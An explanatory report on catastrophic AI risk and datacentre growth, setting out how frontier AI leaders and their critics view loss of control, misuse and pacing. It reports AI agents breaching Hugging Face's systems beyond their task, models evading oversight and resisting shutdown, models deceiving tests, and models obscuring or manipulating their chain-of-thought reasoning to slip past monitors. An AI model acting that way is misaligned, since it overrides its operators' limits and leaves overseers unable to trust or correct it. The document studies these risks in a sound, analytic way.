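# What AI executives and the public think about catastrophic AI risk while datacentres multiply

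## What is catastrophic AI risk, and what do datacentres have to do with it?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems, such as the power grid or the food supply. The harm could come from people who misuse AI or from AI acting on its own. Existential risk is the narrower chance that AI leads to human extinction or to humanity permanently losing control of its future. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors would still govern themselves and could rebuild.

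The most capable AI runs in datacentres, large buildings full of specialised chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. The companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe are among the heaviest users of datacentres, and they want many more. Whether this expansion conflicts with their warnings depends on how the danger would arise and how much of it comes from computing power.

### The 2023 extinction statement

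The public debate took its present form on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...".

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three chief executives of leading AI developers among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for computer science, also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

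The organisers deliberately kept the statement to one sentence. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up discussion. Because the statement is so short, it gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, and it doesn't commit signatories to build less. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it and go on training larger models without contradicting it. But they did publicly acknowledge that the technology they were developing belonged in the same class of problem as nuclear war.

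### Misuse, loss of control and social harm

People who agree that AI is dangerous may have different risks in mind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts the risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Each category includes both minor and severe harms.

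Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Much of the documented harm consists of scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. The catastrophic version involves weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Designing a dangerous pathogen takes expertise, and the fear is that AI will supply it to people who have none. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a recent international consensus of experts to that effect. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because the tests did not show that the models would give such help. The evidence is firmer for cyberattacks, where security analysts at AI companies have caught state-associated groups using AI tools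 in real operations.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's 40-expert Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, named three conditions for it in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): the system has a misaligned goal (one its makers did not want), it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. All three conditions were met in summer 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves.

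Earlier in the year, Bengio and colleagues had written that AI systems showed early signs of evading oversight and resisting shutdown but were not yet highly capable of either, according to a summary by Inside Privacy. They also wrote that experts differed widely on how likely a real loss of control was. In the Hugging Face breach, the behaviour occurred outside the laboratory, though people managed to stop it. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

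Social harm is the broadest of the three dangers. Bengio and colleagues include job losses and threats to human autonomy in this category, and they find the effects on employment mixed so far. Mass unemployment would be grave, but it would not by itself amount to mass death or the collapse of vital systems, and its remedies (retraining, taxes, welfare) have little in common with those for a rogue AI agent or an engineered virus. Surveys may not distinguish between these dangers. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future. Respondents could have agreed because they fear bioterrorism or because they expect AI to leave a generation without work.

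### What a p(doom) figure means

Insiders often summarise their views as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. The notation comes from probability theory and makes the number look more rigorous than it is. Nobody can calculate p(doom) from past cases, the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

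People who make these guesses also define "doom" differently. According to Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Estimates can also differ in their time horizon and their assumptions about safeguards.

One person can truthfully give very different estimates of AI risk, depending on which outcome, period and conditions she is asked about. An imaginary forecaster puts the chance of human extinction at 1 percent by 2036 and 5 percent this century, provided that governments enforce strong safeguards. Her estimate for any catastrophe this century, including extinction, is 15 percent with those safeguards and 40 percent if governments enforce nothing. If she thinks governments are 60 percent likely to act, her overall chance of catastrophe this century is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4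 × 40 = 25 percent. Readers who saw only her 1 percent and 40 percent estimates could mistake them for the views of two people, an optimist and a pessimist.

Axios put Elon Musk at around 20 percent and Amodei at 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome, but gave no date or condition for either figure, so a reader cannot tell whether the two men disagree. A chart from Simon Fraser University, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, handles this problem better. It groups people by their reasoning about whether outside controls on AI can be enough, includes a warning against comparing the numbers directly, and marks those who lead or co-founded companies that build these systems. A p(doom) figure is a rough sign of how seriously a person takes the danger, but it is too imprecise for calculations, and a gap of five or ten points between two people may mean nothing.

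### How computing power bears on the danger

Datacentres matter to these risks in three ways, the most familiar of which is training. A model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, chips run the model over an enormous quantity of text and adjust the numbers after each attempt to predict what comes next, so that its predictions gradually improve. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems, and the training process reinforces the behaviour that scored well. Engineers describe the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and more operations have generally produced more capable models. Dangerous skills tend to develop alongside useful ones. For example, a model that is good at finding and fixing flaws in software is also good at finding flaws to exploit.

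A model's owner can run as many copies of it as the available chips allow. The chips that serve millions of ordinary customers will also serve a malicious one. The number of chips also limits how many AI agents can work at the same time, and people will find it harder to supervise a hundred thousand agents than ten.

The third use, research, gets less attention from outsiders. Denain and Wu, who write for the research group Epoch AI, point out that the training run that produces a finished, named model is only the last step of a long exploration. Before that run, a company uses computing power for experiments at various scales, for generating artificial training data and for models it never releases. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, a split of roughly 60 to 40.

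The computing power used for research is also connected to the fear of losing control, because AI now does part of the work of developing AI. Anthropic states in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems are increasingly building the next version of themselves, and it proposes to publish how it divides its computing power as one of three measures of this process. If AI took over the research entirely and each generation produced a more capable one, the result would be recursive self-improvement. Many of those who worry about this expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, before anyone knows how to control it.

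Danger does not simply grow in step with the number of chips, because capability also depends on how models are trained. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discusses how companies might slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Kaplan wrote that most of the recent gains have come from better algorithms, which extract more capability from the same amount of arithmetic. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), and some of them set new performance records, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Three successive Claude models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but reinforcement learning led to rising scores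 of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, Kaplan said computing power, which datacentres supply, is perhaps still the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning all consume it. Researchers find better algorithms largely by trying ideas out, and each trial needs chips.

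One can put rough numbers on this. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a simple model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI as well as of people. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46 percent, doubling computing alone speeds it up by about 37 percent, and only doubling both doubles the pace. The model bears on a dispute about how much AI is speeding up its own development. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, credited about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong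 incentive to give them more chips, and that AI's own share falls below half after allowing for this. The evidence cannot yet settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative and Tadepalli's correction rests on an inference about incentives. On either view, AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas.

Kaplan's point is a serious problem for using computing power as a trigger for regulation. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman and his fellow co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence, and they thought that tracking computing and energy use could make it workable. The idea is appealing because datacentres are harder to hide than algorithms. Legislators in California and New York later set 10^26 training operations as the threshold for models covered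 by their AI safety laws. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold, and since June the company has urged lawmakers to lower it to 10^25.

Not every datacentre serves the most capable AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Companies used much of the rest to choose posts and advertisements for social media feeds, or to run smaller models for other businesses. So a new datacentre may have little to do with catastrophic risk. That could change, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole. If they started with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled the amount they had each year while the world total tripled, they would use about four fifths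 of the total within five years.

### Who has a stake

Frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's AI business) develop the most capable general models. Their leaders have issued most of the industry's warnings. These companies need computing power to stay at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, mainly from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large datacentres and lease out the capacity. Hyperscalers gain when demand for computing grows, whichever developer wins, but they lose heavily if they build datacentres and the demand doesn't arrive. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, profit earlier, when the datacentres are equipped.

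The roles overlap. Google develops frontier models, designs chips and rents computing to Anthropic, a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire datacentre from Musk's company, another competitor. An executive who talks about AI risk may therefore be speaking as a developer, a supplier of computing or a customer for it, and sometimes as two of these.

Employees see unreleased systems before anyone else does, but their pay comes from the companies they might want to criticise. Some still speak out. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic wrote publicly that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". The public would suffer any catastrophe and lives beside the datacentres, but has no say in what companies train or how much they build. Yoshua Bengio took up the public's case in September 2026. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he complained that the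 companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution, and say they are locked in a race to make those products more powerful.

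## What do the leaders of frontier AI companies say about the danger?

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI business have all said in public that AI could end in disaster, and all four companies are still building it. Their fears differ, with some warnings about people misusing AI and others about AI pursuing the wrong goals. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders added a warning about AI that has good goals but is too far beyond human understanding for anyone to control.

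### Dario Amodei

Amodei's early warnings were about biology. In July 2023 he told the US Congress that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two to three years, according to a collection of executives' statements from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. When the three years ended in July 2026, several companies could not rule out that their models would help novices with such weapons. The warning therefore looks reasonable, but it has not been confirmed.

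In 2025 his warnings grew broader. He wrote that "powerful AI", comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", might exist by 2026 or 2027, and he spoke of threats to "the lives of millions of people". He also warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. His October 2025 statement on American leadership in AI was milder. According to the Future of Life Institute, he wrote that AI should advance "human progress, not peril", and he gave as much space to useful products as to honesty about risks.

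*Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) quotes his best-known estimate, a 25 percent chance that the future goes "really, really badly". *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 25 percent, the same as Axios. Neither journalist dates the estimate, so we can't tell from the two figures whether he has become more worried. The wording is also loose, since "really, really badly" would cover both a permanent dictatorship and extinction.

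More recently, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He objects to treating the danger as a fixed chance, like a roll of "grim cosmic dice", and says people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. His 25 percent estimate is consistent with this view only if it averages the risk over the choices he expects people to make, including careless ones.

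Amodei builds AI partly for its medical promise. In the first of his two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also believes that if careful companies didn't develop AI, authoritarian states would develop it first.

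Amodei also argues that Anthropic improves its competitors' practices, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, a few job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the effect is stronger when Anthropic is in the lead, but concedes that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and an outsider would have to judge whether the improvement in competitors' practices outweighs the acceleration.

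Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Until 2026, Amodei's answer to the danger was to build AI carefully. In September of that year he concluded, for two reasons, that care was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

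The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Amodei wrote that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. OpenAI described something similar that month. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's AI agents were doing three days' work for every day's work by its human researchers. Amodei fears that this process, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces. If much of the acceleration comes from extra chips, as Tadepalli argues, AI is contributing less to its own development than Amodei supposes, but safety researchers would be short of time either way.

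His second reason is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little damage, but Amodei says that a group with the same faulty goals and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months (between March and September 2027), such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't say how likely he thinks this is.

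The inference assumes that AI's goals will stay as faulty as they were while its abilities grow, which may not happen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. But Pachocki doubts that alignment will improve fast enough to stay ahead of general ability, and Amodei points out that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

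Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when people were already proposing one, because researchers would have had little dangerous behaviour to examine. Models then could not act coherently in the world for long, and they were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct, and he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

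The history of the field gives this argument some support. Pachocki says most concrete progress on alignment has come from progress in AI generally. For example, researchers could not monitor a model's written reasoning until models could reason in writing.

Yet Amodei's argument covers only one use of the extra time. He also wants a slower pace so that society can deliberate about how to use AI, and legislators could have started deliberating in 2023 with the models available then. His reasoning also makes a slowdown risky to time. If researchers can learn to prevent dangerous behaviour only from models that are nearly capable of doing great harm, the best time to slow down is shortly before the point when being late would be most dangerous, and nobody knows exactly when that is.

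### Sam Altman's changes of tone

Altman's language has varied more than Amodei's. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us", wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were existential, and urged senators to introduce federal licences and outside audits. OpenAI mainly justified building AI by saying it would lead to "a much better world than what we can imagine today", as it wrote in a 2023 post proposing an international inspectorate.

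By 2025 Sam Altman sounded calmer. He told lawmakers that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* he predicted that living through the arrival of far more capable AI would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society adapts quickly.

A distinction OpenAI drew that November partly explains this. In *AI progress and recommendations*, the company said that AI at roughly its then-current level should spread everywhere with minimal extra regulation. It called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and said nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. Someone can therefore be relaxed about today's AI while being alarmed about its successors. The distinction explains less well how Altman went from asking for licences to calling government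 approval disastrous.

The milder tone lasted into April 2026. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, began with the danger that a handful of companies would control superintelligence and hold power over everyone else. Further down, he mentioned new pathogens and cyberattacks as problems for society as a whole to defend against. He argued that OpenAI was pushing to build datacentres "all around the world" because computing has to be plentiful and cheap if everyone is to share in the prosperity that AI brings. He expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. But he also said that OpenAI's past worry about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, had been misplaced.

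Altman raised concentrated power again in August, when he told the podcaster David Senra that a few companies or people might end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their say, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). By then he had also begun to talk publicly about loss of control. In June, he and Pachocki wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and "dangerous", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

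In September the danger of losing control became the main concern. In an interview summarised in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman called the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would have no problem disappointing investors if he had to pause or stop development. On 13 September he welcomed a slower pace so that capabilities would not "get ahead of alignment and monitoring", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

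Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model unless the company can make a credible case that people can control and monitor it and that it follows human intent. This is called a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough. The standard is less demanding than refusing all gambles, because a safety case can show that a risk is small but not that it is absent. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Shontell's article gives percentages for Musk and Amodei but none for Altman, so readers don't have even a rough idea of the risk he would accept.

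### Jakub Pachocki on why OpenAI cannot be sure of its own models

On 6 September 2026, Pachocki gave the technical background to these fears in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which describes AI as "grown more than designed". Training produces a system so complex that engineers can study small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists study a brain, but cannot describe how the whole system works. Each large training run is therefore an experiment, and the results sometimes surprise the people who ran it.

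The main difficulty is that models must act in situations their training did not cover. Pachocki distinguishes an AI that tries to accomplish the goal it was given from one that holds to good principles even when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or its surroundings are unfamiliar. Holding to good principles matters more in the long run, and developers have two main ways to train for it.

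In the first approach, another AI usually judges the model's behaviour against a written set of principles, and training rewards behaviour that fits. This works well on average but can fail in situations unlike those in training. The second approach uses carefully chosen texts to give the model a well-behaved character from the start. But when developers later train the model to achieve very hard objectives, it can learn to distort its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever gets the task done.

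Because neither method is reliable, Pachocki argues that checking a model is arguably even more important than training it well. OpenAI's main check is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company tries not to reward or punish that text, since a model penalised for writing down a bad plan might learn to leave the plan out. Reading the chain of thought has let researchers see how models arrive at their actions, but OpenAI's own evaluations indicate that it is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers often do have to reward or punish those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

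Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to repair some of this, for instance by also reading signals from inside the model's network. But he concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His evidence comes largely from inside OpenAI, where outsiders cannot easily check it, though a chief scientist has little obvious reason to understate how well his company's main safety tool works.

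Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. But he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes a company can't stay at the frontier otherwise. He stresses that this doesn't make faster progress the right choice for the field as a whole, which he thinks should move more slowly.

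### Altman and Brockman on aligned AI beyond human control

Amodei and Pachocki both treat alignment as unfinished. In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, questioned whether finishing it would be enough. At a New York Times event on 18 November they agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", though they differ on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Altman said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He also said people in Silicon Valley increasingly discuss a future in which AI gradually takes over decisions in large industries and institutions.

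Brockman shares Pachocki's concern that researchers will find it harder to monitor models that no longer write out their reasoning. He also shares Pachocki's main reason for continuing. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the event, he argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so the people who defend computer systems need the newest models too.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the two men called it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but said they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that even if developers aligned AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

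A government might ask a superintelligent system to redesign the national power grid. Even if the system sincerely tried to serve the public, its plan could rest on reasoning that no engineer can follow. Officials could accept or refuse the plan, but they couldn't tell whether it was good, and they would have to trust the same system to explain its reasoning fairly. After ten such plans had worked, refusing the eleventh would seem foolish. The officials would then decide very little, even though the system had not rebelled or seized anything.

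The power to stop an AI system is of little use to people who can't tell when to use it, even if the system is perfectly aligned, wants people to stay in charge and stops whenever they ask. Nor could anyone be sure that the alignment was perfect, given what Pachocki reports about monitoring. The argument is also partly about values. Someone who cared only about results might be content to live under a wise and benevolent machine, but Altman and Brockman want to preserve individual agency and humanity's control over its own future, and good results would not make up for losing them.

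This leads to a stricter condition than Amodei's. If safety depends only on better alignment, a developer that achieves it can go on to more capable systems, but if safety also depends on understanding, the developer has to wait until people can keep up. The limits could therefore rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The two men wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

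### Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim

Hassabis has changed his language less than Altman. In October 2023 he argued that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. The international response to climate change had come too late, he said, and "we can't afford the same delay with AI". In 2025 he compared AI to nuclear energy, which people can use for good but which could also be "terribly destructive".

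He was also very worried that AI systems might deceive people. He called this "incredibly dangerous" and encouraged government security institutes to investigate it. Deception undermines every other precaution, because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass them. He thought then that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, was only a "handful of years away". The Future of Life Institute notes that Sundar Pichai, chief executive of DeepMind's parent company, Google, took a different view. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he suggested that the biggest risk could be missing out.

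Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside Hassabis. In August 2026 Royle asked her how likely extinction was. "It's not zero," she replied, and anything more precise would be "just me guessing". Her answer is compatible with both one chance in a million and Amodei's 25 percent. She thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk, and recalled that investors in the internet and social media had not discussed what could go wrong as they should have.

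Ibrahim is building the technology because she thinks it could help with disease, extreme weather and industrial waste. She wants companies to reduce the risks while pursuing these opportunities, and she is equally sceptical of confident predictions of paradise and precise estimates of doom.

### Elon Musk

Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors. He called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and in September 2023 he told senators there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all". At a summit in Saudi Arabia in October 2024, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent. Shontell reported in September 2026 that his estimate had hovered in that range.

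It is not clear what Musk's figure of 10 to 20 percent includes. In November 2025 he said, according to the Future of Life Institute, that in the long term "AI's gonna be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans". Humanity permanently losing control of its future is an existential catastrophe under the definition used here, and Musk appears to expect it if people build AI that vastly exceeds human intelligence. His figure must therefore leave out futures in which AI rules and treats people well, which Altman and Brockman would count as failures.

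This also helps to explain Musk's optimism. In 2026 he told *The Economist* that "money won't matter in 2036", because AI and robots would make goods so cheap that governments could give everyone a high income. A person who sees a 10 to 20 percent chance of disaster can expect abundance without contradicting himself, since he considers it at least 80 percent likely.

Musk has maintained that his company needs to build powerful AI before others do. In August he gave a reason for this that Landymore (2026) found impossible to follow, in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*. A month later Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down with the words "Dario is right" (Prior, 2026, *Musk Backs Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*). By November he was mocking Anthropic's fears and warning that the company could create the superintelligence it was afraid of. Anthropic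 had meanwhile agreed to pay Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026).

### The positions side by side

Amodei and Musk express the danger as a percentage, while the others describe it in words. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have also said more explicitly than the leaders of DeepMind and Musk's company what would make them stop or wait.

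| Leader | Danger named | Estimate | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | 25% that the future goes "really, really badly"; also reported as 10–25% | Slower progress with outside checks; would stop if safe building seemed impossible |
| Altman | Concentrated power; pathogens and cyberattacks; control passing to AI | No percentage | A credible safety case before training or release |
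| Brockman | Control passing to AI; models that people can't monitor; attackers with advanced AI | No percentage | Adequate safeguards before each new level of capability |
| Pachocki | AI that acts on bad goals in unfamiliar situations, unnoticed | No percentage | Scaling only as far as confidence in safety allows |
| Hassabis | Destructive uses; AI that deceives people | No percentage | No explicit stopping point; wants an early international response |
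| Ibrahim | Human extinction | "It's not zero" (August 2026) | No explicit stopping point; wants companies to reduce risks while pursuing benefits |
| Musk | AI that "goes bad" | 10–20% (October 2024) | No explicit stopping point; endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 |

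## Which industry leaders reject the warnings, and on what grounds?

Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Yann LeCun, a founder of modern AI research, deny that AI is about to wipe out humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objects more to calls to slow down than to the idea that AI needs care. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify, and they don't all agree with one another.

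### Jensen Huang

In July 2026 Huang told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). He sounded milder at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace. When Donald Trump phoned him on stage to call the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, Huang was friendly to the president. But he also praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over the danger, and advised developers who felt that their company was "out of control" to stop or slow down (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*).

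Four days later CBS News released part of an interview in which Huang said there was a "0%" chance that the world would end in 2030. He called the predictions irresponsible and suspected that the people making them had "ulterior reasons", but he said concerns about AI safety were legitimate (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, treats Huang's later statement as a reversal and misdates the earlier one, but the two are easier to reconcile than the headline suggests. Huang told CBS that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", which still requires a company that has lost control to stop. On 23 September he told the podcaster Ezra Klein more bluntly that if laboratories insist nobody can control their products, "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia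 CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

Huang's estimate of zero risk covers only the next few years. Coxon wrote that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Huang's estimate contradicts that belief. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent and Amodei's 25 percent don't have that deadline, so they are compatible with his estimate. Someone could agree with Huang about the years to 2030 and still see a 20 percent risk over the rest of the century. His July remark had no time limit, so it needs much more support.

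### Yann LeCun

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. He was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs in Paris. In October he told Forlini that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

LeCun's technical case begins with the limits of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He said it doesn't understand the physical world well enough to interpret its surroundings and predict what will happen next (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also expects AI to improve gradually and in many fields, so he rules out the sudden arrival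 of a system powerful enough to dominate everyone.

AMI Labs is trying to supply the missing ability with "world models", which predict how a situation will change so that a machine can test a plan before acting on it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end. If he is right, larger language models will not lead to superintelligence, however many datacentres companies build for them.

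The two exceptions are the argument's weak point. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to understand the physical world. An AI that can't load a dishwasher could still shut down a hospital's computers or help design its own successor.

LeCun's argument would also stop applying if AMI Labs succeeded. He thinks today's AI is harmless because it lacks the understanding that the company is trying to give machines. Without that argument, he would have to rely on a separate claim he made in Seoul, that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

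### Mark Zuckerberg and his AI chief

Zuckerberg once openly dismissed the warnings. In 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in April 2024 he said nothing the field would build in the following year came close to posing an existential risk. Both remarks appear in Lovely's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*.

Zuckerberg's position in 2026 is different. In July he said it was "literally impossible" for a single benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once (Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). In August he argued in an essay that companies should share superintelligence as widely as possible (CBS News, 2026, *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*). He wants to keep power balanced among many people and businesses, each with its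 own capable AI.

On 15 September, Zuckerberg (2026) responded to the calls for a slowdown in a post on X. He wrote that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, because customers won't use agents that ignore their wishes and companies are liable for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same. He also committed Meta to using most of its computing power to serve people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

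These incentives work well against everyday faults but less well against catastrophe. A terrorist who asks for help with a pathogen wants an agent that obeys, so customer demand gives no protection against him. Liability is also limited, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and nobody could sue after human extinction.

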